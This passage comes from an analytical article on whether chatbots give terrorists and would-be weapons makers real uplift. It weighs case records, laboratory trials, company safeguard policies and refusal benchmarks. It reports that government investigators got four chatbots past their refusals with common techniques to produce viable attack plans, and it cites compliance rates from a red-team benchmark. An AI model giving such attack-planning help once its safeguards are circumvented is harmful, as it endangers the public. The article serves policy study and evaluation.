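Even with more interviews and better chat logs, the public record would be skewed, because chat logs usually come to light only after an attack or an arrest. Someone who asked a chatbot about explosives and gave up after a refusal or a useless answer will rarely appear in the record, and neither will someone whom a chatbot talked out of the idea. The record therefore leaves out many of the cases in which chatbots made an attack less likely.

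Public cases also leave out some of the most capable attackers, who may delete their chats or never get caught. People can download some models and run them on their own computers, where no company can see the conversation. If the attackers they leave out benefit most from chatbots, public cases understate how much chatbots help attackers.

Press coverage and police work probably make chatbot use more common among known plots than among all plots. A bomber who consulted ChatGPT is more newsworthy than one who watched videos, and investigators who have heard about earlier cases are more likely to look for chat logs. AI companies can also report suspicious users to the police, which may make plotters who use chatbots easier to catch than those who don't.

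A rise in the number of plots involving chatbots is particularly easy to misread, since it can result from wider chatbot use alone. Suppose that 100 people plot attacks every year, and that they use chatbots as often as everyone else does. If the share of the population using chatbots rises from 20% to 60%, the number of plots involving one triples from 20 to 60, even if chatbots are no help at all. The increase that Broekaert and Webber found in 2025 may have other causes too, but the number of plots alone is not enough to establish that.

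What is missing is the number of plotters who used no chatbot. With that number, researchers could borrow a method from epidemiology, the case-control study, and compare plots that succeeded with plots that failed. In an invented example, 60 of 100 successful plotters used a chatbot, as did 40 of 100 unsuccessful ones:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot | 60 | 40 | 60/40 = 1.5 |
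| Used no chatbot | 40 | 60 | 40/60 ≈ 0.67 |

The odds of success are about 2.25 times as high with a chatbot (1.5 ÷ 0.67). If 60% of both the successful and the unsuccessful plotters had used one, the ratio would be 1, and the chatbot would appear to make no difference. A collection of chatbot attacks includes only the 60 successful users, so it would look the same in both cases.

Even a complete table would not prove that chatbots caused the difference, because plotters choose whether to use a chatbot. Failed plots are also harder to count, because some are never discovered. Such a table would still be much better evidence than a list of chatbot cases, but nobody has published one.

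Part of the reason is that no single organisation has all the information. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies may notice suspicious users, intelligence agencies may hold classified reports, and researchers like Juelich may learn more from interviews, but nobody can combine this information. She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives would share what they know. The companies' records would be especially useful for estimating uplift because they also include people who asked for help with an attack but never carried one out.

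## Which evidence each camp trusts, and why

### Sceptics, who want demonstrated use

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who study protective security at Coventry University, argued against alarm in May 2026. They focus on what terrorists have actually done with chatbots. They think the known cases show terrorists doing familiar things faster, such as researching targets, and little that is new. History partly supports this view. While presidents and prime ministers were warning about weapons of mass destruction, attackers were turning to knives and vehicles. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s, but never demonstrated a serious operational capability.

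They also argue that alarm grows through repetition. When people hear a claim often, it starts to seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein named this process an "availability cascade". Fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Warnings about cyberterrorism followed, yet nobody has confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist.

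Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, takes a similar position in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). He accepts that chatbots give attackers information faster, but doubts that this makes attacks more "successful". He expects more attacks to involve AI, but doesn't necessarily expect the total number of attacks to rise.

In making the sceptics' case, Glazzard and his colleagues accepted that terrorists were increasingly using generative AI, but cited an observation by Thomas Hegghammer, who studies jihadism, that jihadists did not seem to be using it, because they had no operational need. Two months later, Juelich published interviews with former members of Boko Haram, who described specialist units, paid subscriptions and, according to HSToday, a training session for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. If these accounts are even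 roughly right, Hegghammer's observation was wrong about at least one large group.

The claim about efficiency is easier to defend, since Juelich does not say that chatbots enabled otherwise impossible attacks. But efficiency matters a great deal in war. If a group can send 20 fighters where it used to send 200, it can attack more often without learning to do anything new.

Waiting for demonstrated use also takes a long time. The interviews came out in July 2026 and mostly concerned events in 2023 and 2024. A two-year delay may be tolerable for improvements to familiar weapons, but with a pathogen that could start a pandemic, the first demonstrated use could be the disaster itself.

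### Police and field researchers, who trust cases

The sheriff in Las Vegas, Tech Against Terrorism and Juelich all rely on evidence from real attackers, who have motives, time and persistence that volunteers lack. A trial participant who is refused may move on to the next task, but Boko Haram's trained users asked their foreign contacts for help or switched accounts. Juelich therefore wants companies to test their safeguards against "trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". RAND's teams of three, with up to 80 hours per person, barely resemble such a group.

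Real cases also show what attackers use chatbots for, which experimenters otherwise have to guess. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that the focus on catastrophic weapons overlooks an "operational middle ground" of everyday problems. Hersman agreed, and gave surveillance and target selection as examples. This is a good reason to study different tasks, but it does not show how much chatbots help with them.

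Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, conceded to DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but he worries more that a chatbot can act as "a bomb-making coach". An article on the organisation's research, *Guardrails Under Test*, says the usual objection, that the information was already online, assumes that one decisive answer turns an incapable person into a capable one. Small corrections and encouragement over a long conversation might have the same effect.

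That is plausible, and a trial built around short, separate questions would miss it. But coaching can also fail, and such failures rarely appear in police files. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions that a leading AI company disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model.

Police also have reason to care about chatbots because chat logs are evidence of intent. Detectives can use the logs to learn what a suspect planned and when, even if the chatbot made no difference to the attack.

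### Biosecurity researchers, who disagree about the same trials

Most people who study the threat of biological weapons rely on experiments because they cannot wait for real attacks to provide evidence. They still draw different lessons from those experiments, including the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

One of the researchers who ran the trial wrote about it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Many people expected that knowledge to carry over to lab work. When the trial found no significant effect on the full set of core tasks, several of them lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

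They had good reason to. The forecasts had implied a gain of 15 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the true difference, calculated from the number of people who finished in each group, runs from about 10 points worse with chatbots to 7 points better. The trial counts strongly against a gain as large as the forecasters expected, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of a very low success rate. People who find the trial reassuring and people who don't may be thinking about different sizes of effect.

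Other researchers treat the result as a lower bound that is already out of date. Companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. Participants may also have been slow to learn how to use chatbots well, and outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. But the trial could also have overstated the danger, because it gave people a laboratory, training in using chatbots, and models without the usual safety classifiers, and a lone attacker might have none of these. The post for METR therefore leaves open whether such trials underestimate or overestimate real effects, and no one knows whether the result is a lower bound.

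The author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker question-and-answer tests that companies can run on every model. This trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading set of biology test questions. Finding people who can run such a trial is harder than funding it, since this one took four people more than a year. The author accepts the gaps between trials only where a company can tighten its safeguards afterwards, which it cannot do with a model that people have already downloaded.

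### Novices or experts?

The trial tested only one danger, that a novice could do laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. Some researchers think this is the wrong question, because people who already have skills are closer to being able to make a weapon and may need only a little help. A simple calculation shows why both groups matter. The number of extra people who become capable is the size of the group multiplied by its uplift:

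extra capable people = N × (p₂ − p₁)

Suppose a chatbot raises the success rate of 20,000 experts from 10% to 15%, which adds 1,000 capable people. If it also raises the success rate of 10 million novices from zero to 0.01%, that adds another 1,000. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 680 people per group to detect the first effect reliably, and tens of thousands per group to detect the second. A trial of novices can therefore miss an effect that matters as much as one among experts.

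Novices are still much easier to study than experts. Expert teams are hard to recruit, and success is hard to define when the task is to design something new. Such research can also produce dangerous knowledge, so it needs stricter oversight.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue in a 2025 paper for RAND that many safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge, meaning hands-on skill that people cannot easily put into words, as an obstacle that keeps novices from making biological weapons. They say that people can write down much more of the work than is usually assumed, and that chatbots can already describe the important steps accurately. They also point to people who did difficult technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for his attack in 2011.

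The Norwegian case supports their general point, but it involved explosives rather than viruses. The bomber also succeeded more than a decade before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that a determined amateur did not need a chatbot to build a bomb.

The laboratory trial is awkward for both sides of this argument because it cannot separate two explanations for its low success rate. Few novices finished, even with chatbots and weeks of practice, as one would expect if hands-on skill matters. But the chatbots also gave wrong information, including incorrect sequences and materials, and better models may fix those errors.

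In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) put more weight on experience. They argue that people gain practical knowledge in conflict zones that openly available AI cannot give them, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions and evade countermeasures. They write that what has spread so far is "human skill, not AI knowledge".

### AI companies, which have to decide first

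A company with a finished model has days or weeks to decide on its safeguards, but a rigorous trial takes months. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. These included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it adopted the safeguards without having established that the model could give such help.

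Such a rule reverses the usual burden of proof, under which someone who wants to restrict a product has to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic instead has to show that its model is safe enough to do without the restriction. The laboratory trial, which finished after this decision, illustrates the difference, because its result is compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the success rate. Someone who demands proof of uplift would therefore add no safeguards, while someone who demands proof that chatbots do not double the success rate would keep them.

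Which rule is better depends on the cost of each mistake. Safeguards are worth having if:

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the model gives dangerous help without them, H is the average harm that they would prevent if it does, and C is what they cost. In an invented example, safeguards that cost $10 million and would prevent $100 billion of harm are worth having even if p is only 1 in 1,000, because p × H is then $100 million. No trial of 150 people can push the probability that low, so demanding proof of danger first would be reckless.

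By the same arithmetic, if H is large enough, the rule justifies almost any precaution, including ones that stop scientists from getting answers to legitimate questions. A company can limit this weakness by stating in advance what size of uplift would worry it and what evidence would lead it to loosen its precautions. Anthropic also sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them, so outsiders have to trust it to decide when it has met its own burden of proof.

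The post for METR adds a practical argument for acting early. Classifiers of this kind probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that starts work only after a trial has found uplift will either delay its model or release it without protection. Early use also gives engineers time to make the classifiers block fewer harmless scientific questions.

### Legislators, who cite refusal tests

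In Congress, the most prominent recent evidence comes from a refusal test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its watchdog agency. GAO released the results in November 2026 as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, had requested the investigation.

GAO chose two scenarios with the help of experts: a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. In spring 2026, it randomly assigned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to the scenarios, two to each. All four produced plans with specific targets and methods in less than 12 hours. Along the way, all four refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance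 and interviews with experts, including the commander of a bomb squad, according to ABC News.

The checks found some mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it.

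The test was not a controlled study, because GAO randomly assigned chatbots to scenarios rather than assigning people to work with or without a chatbot. It also ran the test only once per chatbot. "Viable" means that GAO judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. An investigator with a search engine might have produced a viable plan too.

GAO does make one claim about how long the planning would have taken without chatbots. It acknowledges that the information "wasn't new", but says that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". Its summary of the method doesn't mention anyone writing the same plans without a chatbot, so the weeks or months appear to be an estimate. The people using the chatbots were also professional investigators, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

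Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026) reports a broader benchmark, in which testers sent almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. Around a third of the responses gave "usable uplift". The models refused 57% of the requests outright, and in another 15% of cases they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. They complied with between 17% and 42% of requests, depending on the reason the user gave for the same request.

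Someone had deliberately removed the safety training from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These two do not explain the headline figure. If each model received the same number of prompts, the rate for the other 25 would still be about 28% even if all the answers from these two counted as usable ((27 × ⅓ − 2) ÷ 25).

This benchmark comes closer to measuring uplift than most refusal tests because it has a baseline. The testers ran automated web searches for the same requests, collected what a competent person might find in a similar time, and graded how much the models' answers added. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons that went beyond the public information.

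But the benchmark compares one text with another, and no person tried to use either. People can get much less out of a chatbot than it can provide. On one test in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with chatbots scored about half as high as the best chatbot did alone. Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures conservative because its testers asked each question only once, in English, and never followed up. That is a fair description of the figures as a measure of how readily the models answer, but it does not make them a lower bound on uplift, because a usable answer may still make no difference to whether an attack succeeds.

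An earlier test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate had the same limitation. Testers posed as teenagers planning violence, and eight of ten popular chatbots gave them actionable help, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026).

Companies say that their chatbots refuse to help with attacks, and GAO's test is good evidence that these safeguards can fail. That is enough for Hassan to justify hearings on whether the companies' assurances are reliable, even without proof of uplift. Her further claim that, unless Congress acts, a major attack using AI is a question of "when — not if" needs more evidence, because it also depends on how many people want to attack and what is stopping them now.

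### Pathogens in the experiments, bombs in the cases

These camps are often arguing about different weapons. The controlled studies from RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hong and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all concern biology, and Gupta and colleagues add chemical, radiological and nuclear scenarios. None tests a conventional bombing or shooting. The cases mostly involve bombs, guns and tactics. Some of Juelich's interviewees were open to using weapons that could cause mass casualties, but HSToday notes that the group's use of AI remains conventional.

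A laboratory study that found no significant benefit from using chatbots for virus work therefore does little to contradict a former fighter who says a chatbot improved his group's bombs, and his account doesn't show that the group could make a virus. Amateurs built bombs long before chatbots, so a chatbot may mainly help them work faster and make fewer mistakes. Hardly anyone can make a dangerous virus, so even a small rise in the success rate would matter.

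The camps also care about different parts of the risk. Kempkey and colleagues break the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Experiments measure something like the success rate of attacks, while Hadley's worry about encouragement is partly about the attempt rate. Biosecurity researchers accept weak evidence on both rates because the harm from a successful attack could be enormous. Kempkey and colleagues judge, with moderate confidence based on the documented plots, that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both attempts and successes. They stress that such judgments are about the direction of a change, not its size, so the judgments are compatible with the sceptics' view that the effect so far is small.

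The mismatch also affects policy. According to Tech Against Terrorism, government reviews of new models mainly cover cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and treat terrorism as secondary. Anthropic's rule of May 2025 also concerned weapons of mass destruction. The strictest precautions therefore apply to the weapons with the fewest known cases. This makes sense if severity matters most, but it does little about the attacks people are already planning with chatbots.

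A controlled study of conventional planning could be small. If chatbots cut the work from weeks to hours, as GAO claims, eight teams would be enough to detect the effect. Four teams, chosen at random, would have chatbots, and the other four would have only search engines. The first four finishers could be any of 70 sets of teams, so if chatbots made no difference, the chance that all four chatbot teams would finish before the others is 1 in 70, or about 0.014. Even doubled for a two-sided test, that is below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Nobody would have to build anything, and the experts who checked GAO's plans could score the results without knowing which teams had a chatbot.
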